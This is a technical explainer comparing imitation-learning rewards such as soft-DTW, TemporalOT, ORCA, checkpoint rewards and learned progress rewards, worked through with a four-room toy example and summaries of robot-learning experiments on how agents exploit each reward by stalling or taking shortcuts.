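The *smoothing parameter* σ is positive, and as it approaches 0, soft-DTW becomes ordinary DTW. For example, the soft minimum of 1, 2 and 2 is about 0.45 when σ is 1 and almost exactly 1 when σ is 0.1.

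Soft-DTW in effect averages over all permitted alignments, weighting each in proportion to exp(−cost/σ), so lower-cost alignments count more. None of these alignments runs backwards, so the order still matters. However, the averaging doesn't remove the incentive to stall. The run that stops in B has four alignments tied for the lowest cost, which is 2. They differ only in how they fit the demonstration's C and D into the last few steps. When σ is small, these four dominate the average, so it is also about 2.

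The soft minimum is also differentiable, which is why most work on robot imitation uses soft-DTW as a training loss, not as a reward. Abyaneh and colleagues differentiate it through the policy's whole planned trajectory. Zhang, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *SURE*, compare short sequences of predicted movements with the recorded ones. They correct for a bias in the soft minimum, which makes the cost of comparing a sequence with itself differ from zero:

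S(X, Y) − ½S(X, X) − ½S(Y, Y)

S(X, Y) is the soft-DTW cost of aligning X with Y. σ is lowered gradually during training, so the match starts out smooth and becomes more exact.

Zhang and colleagues also add a separate loss for the distance between the two endpoints, to preserve the progress made by the end. Plain DTW includes this distance too, but only as one term among many. In the four rooms, counting the last frame twice would raise the stalling agent's total distance from 2 to 3 and the prompt agent's to 0.3(H − 1). Stalling would then have the lower total from twelve steps on, instead of from nine. An endpoint loss therefore helps most with sequences of a short, fixed length, such as the ones in *SURE*, because in a long episode the small mismatches still add up to more than the endpoint penalty.

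### Paying for progress

In *Time Your Rewards*, a 2024 workshop paper, Wang, Huey and colleagues trained agents from a single video, using soft-DTW as the reward instead of optimal transport to enforce the order of events. They also added a cumulative bonus, based on the learner's progress at time t, to reduce reward hacking. They report that the combination helped agents reach higher success rates and train more stably. They left a theoretical analysis of reward hacking under different sequence-matching rewards to future work. The DTW reward in the later Lever-pull example had no such bonus, so we can't tell from it whether the bonus would have prevented the stall.

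Whether a bonus prevents stalling depends on how often the agent receives it. Let k_t be the number of demonstration frames the agent has reached in order by step t. In the four rooms, an agent that stalls in B reaches only k = 2, and one that opens the chest reaches k = 4.

Suppose first that the agent receives b once for each new frame. Opening the chest then earns 2b more than stalling. For the prompt agent to come out ahead, with its mismatch of 0.3 per step, the bonus has to satisfy

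b > 0.15(H − 2) − 1

This is 1.7 for 20 steps and 13.7 for 100. A one-off bonus large enough for a short episode can be too small for a long one, because the mismatch keeps reducing the reward after the bonus has stopped.

A bonus of βk_t at every step doesn't have this problem. In D, the agent earns 2β more per step than it would in B, but loses 0.3 more. With β at 0.15 or above, succeeding promptly scores higher than stalling at any episode length.

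However, a recurring bonus can create a new reason to stall if success ends the episode. With β = 1, an agent that opens the chest at step 4 collects 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 in bonuses, while an agent that waits in C until step 8 collects 21. The waiting agent's alignment cost is only 2.5, so waiting is clearly better. If the episode always lasts eight steps, the agent that opens the chest at step 4 keeps collecting 4 per step in D, for a total of 26, and the exploit disappears.

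A recurring bonus can also discourage an agent from attempting a risky step. Suppose k_t falls back to 1 for the rest of the episode if the agent drops the key on the way from C to D. Holding still in C earns 3β per step. Trying for D earns 4β per step with probability q and β otherwise, so it is better only if q is above 2/3. An agent that is still learning may succeed much less often, and will then do better by staying in C. This is a learning failure rather than an exploit, because a skilled agent would earn more by going on. Basing the bonus on the furthest progress so far, which never falls, removes the risk but lets the agent undo its work without losing the bonus.

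Another option is to reward each move to a later demonstration frame. If moving back carries no penalty, the agent can repeat the same advance for more reward. The run A, B, C, B, C, B, C, B contains four forward moves, compared with three on the demonstrated route, and a longer episode allows more. Making the penalty for a backward move equal to the reward for the forward one prevents this. The rewards then *telescope*, meaning the intermediate terms cancel and leave only the difference between final and initial progress. *TimeRewarder* (2025), which learns to estimate progress from videos, gives lower or negative rewards when the agent stalls or moves backwards.

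With a discount factor, the payments no longer cancel exactly, as *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out for rewards based on stepwise improvement. The standard remedy is *potential-based shaping*, which adds

F_t = γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)

where the potential Φ(s) can be any measure of progress in state s. Over H steps, the discounted sum of these terms is

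γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the shaping rewards add up to an amount that depends only on where the agent started. Every behaviour from that start gets the same amount, so the best policies stay the same. *ProgAgent* (2026) treats progress as a learned potential for this reason.

But this guarantee also means that potential-based shaping cannot fix stalling. If the DTW reward ranks stalling above prompt success, adding the same amount to both preserves the ranking. The shaping may help an agent discover C and D sooner, but only a bonus that changes the ranking can remove the exploit, and such a bonus can also introduce a new one.

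### Optimal transport inside a band

Under DTW, an agent can stall with little penalty because each remaining demonstration frame needs only one agent frame to cover it. Optimal transport prevents this because every demonstration frame must be matched to an equal share of the agent's time. Fu and colleagues' TemporalOT keeps these equal shares and makes two changes so that the matching takes the order of frames into account.

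The first change is to the frame distance. Instead of comparing single frames, TemporalOT compares short stretches of k_c frames:

ĉ(i, j) = (1/k_c) Σ_h c(i + h, j + h), for h = 0, …, k_c − 1

This *context cost* averages out some of the noise in the image distances and depends on which way the agent is moving. With k_c = 2, and with the last frame repeated where a stretch runs past the end, the transport cost of the reverse route rises from 0 to 1/2, while the correct route at half speed costs 3/16. The context cost therefore penalizes slow agents less than matching exact pairs of states, which gave a half-speed run a cost of 4/7. Huey and colleagues used a context of three frames in their robot-arm experiments, and warn that a longer one could do harm when the timing differs greatly.

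The other change is a *mask* on the alignment. TemporalOT allows a positive weight only inside a band around the diagonal of the table, where

|i − j| ≤ k_m

If k_m is 0, each agent frame can match only the demonstration frame with the same number, and the reward is time-indexed. If the band covers the whole table, the reward is ordinary optimal transport.

The four-room example shows how much depends on the width. The demonstration has two frames per room (A, A, B, B, C, C, D, D), and the agent has eight steps. The table compares three runs, using single-frame distances and no entropy term. In the first two, a stuck door keeps the agent in A for five steps.

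| k_m | Pause, then correct route: A, A, A, A, A, B, C, D | Pause, then straight to D: A, A, A, A, A, D, D, D | Reverse route: A, A, D, D, C, C, B, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 0 |

The correct route aligns best with the demonstration only when the band has a width of 2. A narrower band can't match the agent's late visit to B with the demonstrator's, and a wider one can match the reverse route's early visit to D with the end of the demonstration.

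For a longer pause, there may be no suitable band width. Suppose the demonstration has four frames per room and the agent spends 13 of its 16 steps in A before visiting B, C and D. This run has a cost of at least 9/16 with any band, because at least 9 of the 13 steps in A have to match frames from other rooms. The reverse route at four steps per room never has a cost above 8/16. DTW gives the delayed but correct run a cost of 0.

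Huey and colleagues found both problems on a robot task. With a half-width of 10 frames, TemporalOT failed to enforce the order of events. With a half-width of 2, it constrained the alignment so tightly that the robot's motion became slow and shaky. They note that choosing the width requires knowing in advance how the agent's timing will differ from the demonstration's.

### Equal time for every frame

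Like the band, the equal shares cause trouble with timing. An agent gets the best reward by spending the same amount of time on each demonstration frame, even if it then fails to finish.

With the same eight-frame demonstration, an agent that keeps to the schedule through C but never reaches D (A, A, B, B, C, C, C, C) has an alignment cost of 1/4 at any band width. An agent that goes straight through the rooms, opens the chest at step 4 and stays there has a cost of at least 3/8. Huey and colleagues give a similar counterexample to TemporalOT, in which a slow learner spends two steps at each of the earlier subgoals and runs out of time, yet earns more than a learner that makes steady progress and completes the task.

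Huey and colleagues observed this failure in Door-open, where a robot arm has to hook onto a door handle and pull the door open. The demonstration showed the approach at normal speed and then sped through the movement after the arm latched on. For this experiment, they used a more tolerant version of TemporalOT that stretches the band to fit sequences of different lengths. The agent still opened the door too slowly and ran out of steps. An agent trained with ORCA, their own reward for covering the demonstration in order, finished in time.

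Giving every frame equal time is so harmful here because the demonstrations were sped up unevenly. The first fifth of each kept its original speed, and the rest was made five to ten times as fast. A 100-frame recording would keep its first 20 frames, while the other 80 would shrink to between 8 and 16, so the first fifth of the movement would make up 56% to 71% of the frames. In a 100-step episode, an agent that gave every frame equal time would have only 29 to 44 steps left for a movement that originally took 80. It would have to linger over the approach and then move about two to three times as fast as the original demonstrator.

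Equal shares can also require an agent to hold a position for longer than it can. In Huey and colleagues' arm-movement tasks for a simulated humanoid, each demonstration had only ten frames and each episode had 120 steps, so equal shares meant holding each pose for 12 steps. The humanoid easily loses its balance, and Huey and colleagues suspect that TemporalOT failed on these tasks because it rewarded the humanoid for pausing in every intermediate pose.

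## Rewarding ordered coverage and progress

DTW lets an agent stall halfway, and TemporalOT can leave it too little time to finish. Huey and colleagues designed the ORCA (Ordered Coverage Alignment) reward to avoid both problems. At each step, the agent earns more if it has covered the demonstration's earlier frames well and in order, and if it currently matches the last frame closely.

### How ORCA computes the reward

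The calculation starts from a *match score* between the agent's frame at step t and demonstration frame j:

P(t, j) = exp(−λ d(t, j))

Here d is the frame distance, and the positive number λ sets how quickly the score falls as d grows. A perfect match scores 1 and a very poor one scores close to 0. Huey and colleagues use λ = 1 and treat the score as the probability that the agent is at frame j.

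A table C then keeps track of *ordered coverage*. The entry C(t, j) measures how well the agent has covered frames 1 to j, in that order, by step t:

C(t, j) = max{C(t − 1, j), C(t, j − 1) P(t, j)}

The first term is the coverage the agent already had, so coverage never falls. The second is the agent's current match with frame j, multiplied by its coverage of all the frames before j. Matching frame j therefore adds little coverage if the agent has skipped frame j − 1. For the first frame, coverage is the best match so far.

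If the demonstration has n frames, the reward at step t is

r_t = C(t, n − 1) P(t, n)

The factor P(t, n) depends on where the agent is now, so the reward drops as soon as the agent leaves the last frame. If the reward were C(t, n) alone, an agent that reached the last frame once would keep earning a high reward wherever it went next, because coverage never falls.

Suppose the match score is 1 for the same room and 0.1 for any other. The agent that needs two steps per room then earns the following on the correct route (A, A, B, B, C, C, D, D).

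| Steps | Room | Coverage of A | Coverage of A, B | Coverage of A, B, C | Match with D | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 3–4 | B | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 5–6 | C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 7–8 | D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total is 2.222. On the shortcut, the agent reaches D with coverage of only 0.01 for the first three rooms, so it earns 0.01 per step there and 0.062 in total. The reverse route at the same speed also earns 0.062.

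ORCA also removes the reason to stall in B. In the DTW example, mismatches of 0.3 per step in C and D eventually made stalling the better choice. On the scale used here, a distance of 1 gives a match score of 0.1, and a distance of 0.3 gives about 0.5. Over eight steps, an agent that goes promptly to D with these mismatches earns about 1.3, while one that stalls in B earns 0.07.

Speed still affects the return. An agent that takes one step per room and then waits in D earns 5.111 over eight steps, more than twice as much as the slow agent. ORCA therefore does not strictly meet the goal of letting agents go slowly without reducing their return. For most robot tasks this is harmless, because finishing sooner is better.

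### Two propositions about order and coverage

Huey and colleagues count a frame as *occupied* when its match score is close to 1. Their proposition about order is that, of two otherwise identical trajectories that occupy frame j at step t, the one that occupied frame j − 1 at some point before t earns more at step t than the one that did not.

Their proposition about coverage concerns two agents with the same history, both at frame j − 1 and never previously closer to frame j. At step t, one stays there and the other moves towards frame j. The agent that moves earns more for that step.

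Each of the two propositions compares the reward at a single step for two trajectories that differ in one respect. They do not compare the total rewards of two quite different runs, such as the correct route and the shortcut. An agent also usually cannot add a visit to frame j − 1 without changing the rest of its run, because the visit takes time.

The coverage proposition also needs an assumption that its statement omits. The proof shows that moving towards frame j raises that frame's coverage, but the reward also depends on the match with the last frame, which the move can lower. Suppose the demonstration is A, B, A, A, where the demonstrator fetches the key and brings it back. An agent waiting in A earns 0.1 per step, because A matches the end of the demonstration. When it enters B, it earns only 0.01. Fetching the key and returning still earns the most overall, since the agent earns 1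 per step once it is back in A, but its reward has to fall first.

### Frames that look alike

The agent can exploit the reward when the frame distance barely separates two rooms. Suppose A and B look alike, with a match score of 0.9, and so do C and D. All other pairs of different rooms still score 0.1.

On the shortcut, the slow agent now covers B at 0.9 without leaving A. In D, it covers C at 0.9 as well. Its coverage of the first three rooms is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which it earns at every step in D. Over eight steps, the shortcut earns 4.878 and the correct route earns 3.838.

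The correct route has the higher reward per step once the agent is in D, 1 instead of 0.81, but the agent gets there four steps later. Over H steps, with H at least 6, the totals are

correct route: H − 4.162

shortcut: 0.81H − 1.602

so the correct route wins only from 14 steps on. An agent that takes one step per room needs only seven. Discounting can make the exploit permanent: at a discount factor of 0.9, which Huey and colleagues used for their robot-arm tasks, the slow agent earns more from the shortcut however long the episode lasts.

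A larger λ would separate the rooms better. If λ is ten times as large, a match score of 0.9 becomes 0.35, and over eight steps the correct route earns 2.70 and the shortcut 0.73. But a score of 0.1 becomes one ten-billionth, so the agent earns almost no reward until it reaches C, and the reward no longer helps it learn to get there.

ORCA's failure on Stick-Push has the same structure. The robot arm starts close to the stick, so its first frames already look somewhat like the frames in which the demonstrator grasps it. Huey and colleagues explain that the agent could partially cover the grasping frames and then cover the later ones well by pushing the bottle without the stick. More generally, they describe a trade-off between covering every frame well, which is often slow, and quickly covering most frames well but a few badly, which fails if the task depends on those few.

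### Pretraining on a time-aligned reward

To fix this, they train the agent on TemporalOT for the first half of training and on ORCA for the second. TemporalOT pushes the agent to spend equal time on each frame, including the grasp. On Stick-Push, the policy from the first half moved slowly and did not pick up the stick. But training that policy further on ORCA produced an agent that grasped the stick quickly and pushed the bottle with it.

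Pretraining changes where learning starts but not the reward, so it can help an agent that has settled on a poor solution when another has a higher return. In the eight-step example above, the shortcut has the higher return, so an agent that started on the correct route would still gain by switching. Because Huey and colleagues don't compare the returns of the two Stick-Push policies, it is unclear whether pushing the bottle directly was an exploit or only a local minimum.

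The remedy also depends on the agent learning something useful from TemporalOT. When the demonstrations had the right timing, pretraining raised the average return from 0.33 to 0.57 of the expert's. On the humanoid tasks, TemporalOT almost always failed, and agents trained on ORCA from the start did better on average.

### Frames out of reach

Because ORCA multiplies match scores, a frame that the agent can't reach lowers the reward for everything after it. Suppose the door to C is locked and only the original match scores of 1 and 0.1 apply. An agent that goes A, B, A, D opens the chest but earns 0.1 per step in D instead of 1. The shortcut earns only 0.01 per step there, so it still ranks lower. But each further unreachable frame of this kind makes the reward ten times smaller, and it soon becomes too small to learn from. Huey and colleagues expect a policy to fail if the demonstration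 contains frames it can never reach, for instance because of the robot's physical limits. They suggest that future work could use ORCA to identify which frames are reachable.

Small mismatches compound in the same way. An agent that matches each of 100 frames with a score of 0.95 ends with a coverage of about 0.006. *TimeRewarder* criticises ORCA for penalising long tasks in this way and for letting an agent skip frames without penalty. The second criticism is too strong. One agent frame can cover several demonstration frames, but each demonstration frame still contributes its own match score, so an agent can skip frames with little loss of coverage only where they look alike.

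### Memory for a reward that depends on the past

In the first example, the agent earns 1 per step in D if it has visited B and then C, and 0.01 if it came straight from A. If the learning algorithm receives only the current room, it has to predict the same value for both cases. Huey and colleagues therefore gave their robot-arm policies a clock. They describe the clock as an empirical trick and leave learning algorithms for history-dependent rewards to future work.

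A clock is a good substitute for memory only if the agent reaches each stage at about the same time in every run. If a door sometimes sticks, the agent may or may not have the key at a given time, and the clock can't distinguish the two cases. ORCA's own table, C, would be more reliable because each row depends only on the previous row and the agent's new frame. The current row therefore contains all the information about the past that the reward depends on.

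### Ordered checkpoints

Huey and colleagues built a simpler reward, called Threshold, as a baseline. It is based on how many demonstration frames the agent has reached in order. The agent has one target frame at a time, starting with the first. When the agent's match with the target passes 0.9 for the robot arm or 0.7 for the humanoid, the next frame becomes the target. The reward is the number of frames completed plus the match with the current target.

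A well-placed threshold can separate look-alike rooms completely. With a threshold of 0.95, an agent in A doesn't complete B, so the shortcut gets no further than the first frame. With a threshold of 0.85, the agent completes A and then B without moving, and later completes C and D from inside D. A high threshold is risky, though, because an agent that picks up the key but matches the demonstration's view of B at only 0.93 gets no credit for B or anything later. ORCA doesn't cut off credit this abruptly, but it can't rule out look-alikes.

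Checkpoints had worked well earlier with a YouTube video as the demonstration. In *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) trained agents on three Atari games in which a player scores only after a long series of correct moves. They placed a checkpoint at every sixteenth frame of one recording. An agent earned a reward of 0.5 for each checkpoint it reached, if the similarity between its frame and the checkpoint was above 0.5. The agent could collect either of the next two checkpoints, so the order was slightly loose.

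The agent is rewarded for each checkpoint only once, so stalling adds no reward, and the reward doesn't depend on how long the agent takes between checkpoints. To guide the agent between checkpoints, Aytar and colleagues gave the policy the agent's distance to the next two. These distances also give the policy some memory, because they show how far along the demonstration the agent is.

With this reward and no access to the game's score, their agent reached 37,233 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,743 for an average human player. It also beat the human average in the other two games, Pitfall! and Private Eye.

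With one checkpoint per room, the correct route earns 2 points and the shortcut earns 0.5, since D can't directly follow A. But because the order is loose, the route A, D, C, D earns 1.5 points even though it skips the key. The route A, B, A, D, which opens the chest, also earns 1.5.

### Learning progress from the order of frames

Aytar and colleagues trained the network that compared frames partly by having it predict how far apart two frames were in a video. Later methods base the reward itself on such predictions. They assume that the task progresses steadily in a successful recording, so later frames are closer to completion. They usually learn from many recordings rather than one.

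The simplest version predicts only which of two frames comes later. Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, trained a network to give each frame a score u, with

Pr(frame i comes after frame j) = exp(u_i) / (exp(u_i) + exp(u_j))

The network learns only from expert videos, so it can give far too high a score to frames unlike any in those videos, and an agent can exploit those scores. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues combine the score with a classifier similar to GAIL's discriminator, which lowers the reward for frames typical of the agent but not of the expert.

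*TimeRewarder* predicts the time between frames as well as their order. For frames u and v of a video with T frames, the label is

(v − u) / (T − 1)

The predicted value from one frame to another is positive when the second frame comes later and negative when it comes earlier. During reinforcement learning, the reward for each step is the predicted value from the agent's previous frame to its new one. An agent that stalls earns about zero, and one that moves backwards loses reward. If the predictions are consistent, the rewards around a loop add up to zero.

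Training the network on forward pairs only, without the reversed pairs, sharply reduced performance on Stick-Push and on the basketball task, where failed grasps are common and the network wrongly treated them as partial success.

With 100 expert videos per task, agents came close to perfect success on nine of ten Meta-World tasks within 200,000 steps. They also outperformed agents trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward on nine tasks. All of these agents also received a bonus for success, set at ten times the largest progress reward in the first hundred runs. Without the bonus, they completed parts of the tasks within the same number of steps, but never a whole task. The result therefore supports using learned progress to guide agents towards a known goal, but not as a complete replacement for a task reward.

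Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, in *PROGRESSOR*, predict where a frame j lies between a starting frame i and a goal frame g:

|j − i| / |g − i|

The network outputs a mean and a variance, and the reward is the mean minus a penalty for uncertainty. This reward measures the current level of progress, while the reward in *TimeRewarder* measures the change. An agent that stalls halfway keeps earning about half the maximum at every step, and an agent that moves back earns less but gets no extra penalty for the retreat.

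Ayalew and colleagues keep training the network on the agent's own runs to correct its predictions for unfamiliar frames. In this method, which they call *push-back*, the new target is 0.9 times the network's current estimate. Their agents received no reward from the environment and outperformed five earlier methods on most of six Meta-World tasks. In two of the tasks, opening a drawer and hammering, the agents overtook the other methods with a tenth of the training budget. In a simple reaching task, however, the return peaked early and then declined. The researchers suspect that push-back was penalising an agent that already behaved much like the expert.

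In Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Then-Act*, only the order counts. They train a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to put shuffled video frames back in order. Shuffling prevents the model from simply giving later positions higher ranks. Every 15 steps of the agent's run, the model ranks the frames of a recent window by progress, and the reward is Spearman's correlation between these ranks and the true order. Without ties, this is

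ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (m(m² − 1))

where m is the number of ranked frames and d is the difference between a frame's predicted and true rank. The first frame of the window only serves as a reference. A run in the right order earns 1 and a reversed one earns −1. Identical frames get random ranks, so a stalled agent earns about 0 on average.

### The learned rewards in the four rooms

The table shows what the slow agent earns over eight steps if each model has learned perfectly from the demonstration A, B, C, D. It leaves out the success bonus, the uncertainty penalty and push-back, and it treats the whole run as a single window for the rank correlation.

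| Reward | Correct route | Shortcut | Reverse route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in progress | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Level of progress | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Rank correlation | 0.95 | 0.38 | −0.20 |

A reward for the change in progress gives the shortcut the full reward, because D comes three frames after A in the demonstration and the agent gains all that progress in one step. With discounting, the shortcut earns more than the correct route because the reward comes sooner. A success bonus fixes this, since only the correct route opens the chest. A reward for the level of progress makes the shortcut an exploit even without discounting. Push-back would lower the agent's reward in D, but the demonstration also contains D, so training on the demonstration keeps raising the estimate.

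The rank correlation orders the three routes correctly here because it compares several frames at once. But it doesn't reward the agent for staying at the goal. If each window covers one lap, an agent that keeps circling the ring at one step per room earns 1 on every lap, while one that stops at the chest earns 1 once and about 0 after that.

Maksyuta and colleagues tested for this kind of problem with recordings edited to run forwards and backwards repeatedly. With one-second windows, the total reward kept rising even though the robot made no overall progress. With windows of about three to five seconds, the total levelled off or fell, and with longer windows the signal faded towards zero. The window has to be long enough to include the retreat as well as the advance.

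On three levels of Catrap, a Game Boy puzzle game, agents trained with the learned reward succeeded in 100%, 72% and 32% of attempts, compared with 50%, 7% and 20% for agents rewarded only for finishing a level. In Kirby, a harder game, the learned reward did worse, with a success rate of 7% compared with 40% for the success signal. On Meta-World tasks, the model sometimes gave high scores to runs that looked plausible but failed, and adding a GAIL-style classifier improved results.

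Rewards based on single frames can fail when a recording returns to an earlier view. If the demonstration is A, B, A, D, the move from A to B is labeled +1/3 from the first visit to A and −1/3 from the second. These labels average to zero, so an agent rewarded for the change in progress earns nothing for moving from A to B to get the key. *TimeRewarder* describes the same problem with a hand that reaches for a drawer and later withdraws, and suggests giving the network several recent frames instead of one. Ayalew and colleagues also list the assumption of steady progress as a limitation.

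### Dependence on the demonstrator's pace

The learned rewards don't use the agent's time step, but their labels can still depend on the demonstrator's timing. Dividing by the length of the video corrects for a uniform difference in speed, but not for a pause. If the demonstrator spends five steps in A instead of one, and then one each in B, C and D, the position of B between the first frame and the last rises from 1/3 to 5/7. A reward for the level of progress would then be more than twice as large in B, although B is no closer to the chest.

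The pause affects a reward for the change in progress less directly. During the pause, identical frames appear in both orders with opposite labels, so staying in A still earns zero. But the step from A to B is credited with some of the demonstrator's waiting time, so it earns more than the equally long step from B to C. Labels that record only order avoid this, because B comes after A however long the demonstrator waits.

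Differences in pace between recordings distort the labels in a similar way. *UR-VC* (2026) points out that a frame close to completion in a slow recording can get a lower label than a less advanced frame in a fast one. It corrects for this by combining the labels of matching states from many recordings. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) instead gives each stage of a task a fixed share of the progress, however long it lasts, and lowers the label while the robot is making a mistake. This removes most of the dependence on pace, but someone has to mark the stages and mistakes by hand.

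A common test of a learned progress reward is whether it rises steadily over successful videos outside its training data. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, object that any score rising with time will pass. They tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots, including runs in which the robot made progress and then lost it. The step-by-step scores tracked elapsed time more closely than the actual state of the task.

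## Experiments that compare the rewards on the same tasks

The four rooms show which behaviours score higher under a reward, but not which ones an agent will learn. Four studies trained agents with several of these rewards on the same tasks. Three include robot-arm tasks from Meta-world, and the fourth uses recorded human movements. In each study, the researchers had helped design at least one of the rewards they compared.

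### Fixed recordings and live practice

Dong, Omori and Ross (2025) made the broadest comparison, on 32 benchmarks, in *Is Optimal Transport Necessary for Inverse Reinforcement Learning?*, another version of their *Minimal Ingredients* paper. They tested plain optimal transport (OT) and TemporalOT, which restricts the alignment to a band of nearby times. They also tested two rewards based on the distance to the nearest demonstration state. One searches the whole demonstration, and the other, segment matching, searches only the part that corresponds to the agent's current step.

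Twenty-three of the benchmarks tested *offline* reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded runs and the agent can't practise. The recordings came from D4RL, a standard collection of simulated tasks. Dong and colleagues removed the true rewards, took the run with the highest true return as the only demonstration, and labelled the data with each imitation reward. They then trained ten policies per dataset with an algorithm called IQL. In the other nine benchmarks, the agent practised *online* for a million steps in Meta-world, with two demonstrations and five training runs per task.

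The table gives average scores. In the offline experiments, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The Meta-world figures are success rates in percent.

| Reward | Locomotion (9 datasets) | Robot hand (8) | Mazes (6) | Meta-world, online (9 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain OT | 73.5 | 17.1 | 64.2 | 43.5 |
| TemporalOT | 77.3 | 17.5 | 63.8 | 50.0 |
| Nearest state | 75.5 | 16.1 | 67.3 | Failed |
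| Segment matching | 78.7 | 16.7 | 64.0 | 45.9 |
| True reward | 78.8 | 18.5 | 65.1 | 20.8 |

In offline learning, ignoring time reduces performance little or not at all. In the mazes, agents trained on the nearest-state reward did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The robot-hand results are weak evidence about the rewards, because behaviour cloning, which uses no reward, also scored 16.1.

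In locomotion, the two rewards with a time constraint lead by a few points, which Dong and colleagues take as evidence that temporal alignment matters. But the lead depends on both the frame distance and the learning algorithm. The table uses cosine distance, and with Euclidean distance plain OT rises to 77.6 while TemporalOT falls to 73.4. When ReBRAC, another offline algorithm, was tuned separately for each reward and dataset, all four rewards averaged between 83.6 and 84.3.

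Dong and colleagues also varied the number of offline demonstrations from 1 to 20. Using more demonstrations makes optimal transport (OT) slower to compute. With 20 demonstrations, labelling one maze dataset took 48 minutes for plain OT and 58 minutes for TemporalOT, while training the policy took only 20 minutes.

The nearest-state reward failed online, and a likely reason is that it doesn't require the agent to go anywhere. In the four rooms, an agent could wait in A for the whole episode and get a perfect score. Plain OT penalises this because it requires the agent to divide its time among all the demonstration frames. Plain OT also ignores order, yet its agents succeeded 43.5% of the time, so ignoring order can't be the whole reason the nearest-state reward failed. Limiting the nearest-state search to demonstration frames close in time also gives the agent a reason to move on. When Dong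 and colleagues compared each agent frame only with demonstration frames up to ten steps away, success averaged 48.7%.

The Meta-world results also directly compare a time-indexed reward with a distribution-matching one. The runs and the demonstrations had the same length, so segment matching became a strict step-by-step comparison. Segment matching beat plain OT on all nine tasks, but only by 2.4 points on average, and most of the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs.

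TemporalOT's lead over plain OT varies more from task to task. About three quarters of it comes from Basketball and Door-lock, where plain OT had standard deviations of about 36 points. On the other seven tasks, TemporalOT leads by only 2 points on average.

### Why fixed recordings might limit exploits

These results don't establish why the nearest-state reward works offline and fails online. A plausible explanation is that offline algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded actions because they can't test other actions. An agent can then use an exploit only if the recordings contain something like it. If every recorded run in the four rooms leaves A within a few steps, the nearest-state reward still gives waiting in A a perfect score, but the agent has little opportunity to choose it.

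However, staying close to the recordings isn't enough by itself. In locomotion, behaviour cloning on the same recordings averaged only 50.4, and UDS, a simple method that labels data with rewards of 0 and 1, averaged 55.0. The imitation rewards averaged at least 73.5, so they evidently help the learner pick out the better parts of the data.

Dong and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much better an offline agent trained on OT can be than one trained on the nearest-state reward. The bound compares the agents' average OT reward, so it doesn't show which reward leads to more success at the task. The proof also contains a term of 1/(1 − γ) that the stated bound leaves out. Since the rewards are at most 1, this term alone is as large as the highest possible return.

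The tasks may explain part of the difference. A simulated runner's state normally includes its velocity, so a runner standing still can't closely match a state from the middle of a run. In a maze, the walls force the agent through the corridors in order, much as a row of rooms would. The Meta-world experiments used camera images, a different learning algorithm and tasks that involve handling objects. Isolating the effect of fixed data would require training agents offline on Meta-world recordings or letting them practise in the mazes.

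### TemporalOT against plain optimal transport

Fu and colleagues tested TemporalOT on the same nine Meta-world tasks. They built on Liu and colleagues' code but made the problem harder by using two demonstrations instead of ten and moving the goal between episodes. They trained five agents per task and counted a run as successful if the task was solved at the run's last step.

| Training signal | Average success |
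|---|---|
| TemporalOT, discount factor 0.9 | 61.1% |
| Plain OT with automatic discount scheduling | 35.9% |
| Plain OT, discount factor 0.9 | 35.5% |
| Plain OT, discount factor 0.99 | 27.8% |
| True success signal | 20.8% |
| Adversarial imitation from observations | 5.2% |
| Behaviour cloning | 2.5% |

TemporalOT beats plain OT on every task when plain OT uses a discount factor of 0.9, which is the fairest comparison. Push is the only task where another transport reward beats TemporalOT. On that task, TemporalOT reached 8.4%, while plain OT reached 14.2% with a discount factor of 0.99 and 17.2% with automatic scheduling. Plain OT reached only 7.0% at 0.9, so the discount factor probably matters more on Push than the alignment does.

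The best discount factor for plain OT varies widely between tasks. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 increased success on Window-open from 22.4% to 54.0% but reduced it on Basketball from 76.6% to zero. Plain OT averages 44.0% if we use the better of the two values for each task. This comparison favors plain OT because we choose its discount factor after seeing the results, but TemporalOT's average is still 17 points higher.

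Fu and colleagues removed TemporalOT's two changes one at a time to see how much each contributed. The changes are the band and the context cost, which compares short stretches of frames instead of single ones. Removing either made the results worse. The band mattered more on Door-open, and the context cost mattered more on Stick-push.

Fu and colleagues also tested faster demonstrations, made by keeping only every second, third or fourth frame. TemporalOT's success rate on Basketball fell from 94.4% to 91.8% at double speed, 77.2% at triple speed and 43.8% at quadruple speed. They suspect that the faster versions lose frames with important information, in which case the drop isn't purely an effect of timing.

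### Demonstrations with uneven timing

Huey and colleagues changed the timing unevenly. They used the same nine tasks plus Door-close, with one demonstration and three training runs per task. Their score is the number of steps the task is in a successful state, divided by the same number for the expert. An agent therefore scores higher if it succeeds early and stays successful, and it can score above 1 if it is faster than the expert.

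For the misaligned demonstrations, they sped up everything after the first fifth of each recording.

| Reward | Original timing | Uneven timing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain OT | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| TemporalOT | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| DTW | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Threshold (ordered checkpoints) | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| ORCA without pretraining | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| ORCA with pretraining | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Plain OT lost the most performance, probably because it allots equal time to each demonstration frame, which makes the agent linger over the approach. DTW did no better, although in principle it tolerates changes of speed. The gaps left by the removed frames may have made stalling rewarding, but DTW already performed poorly with the original timing.

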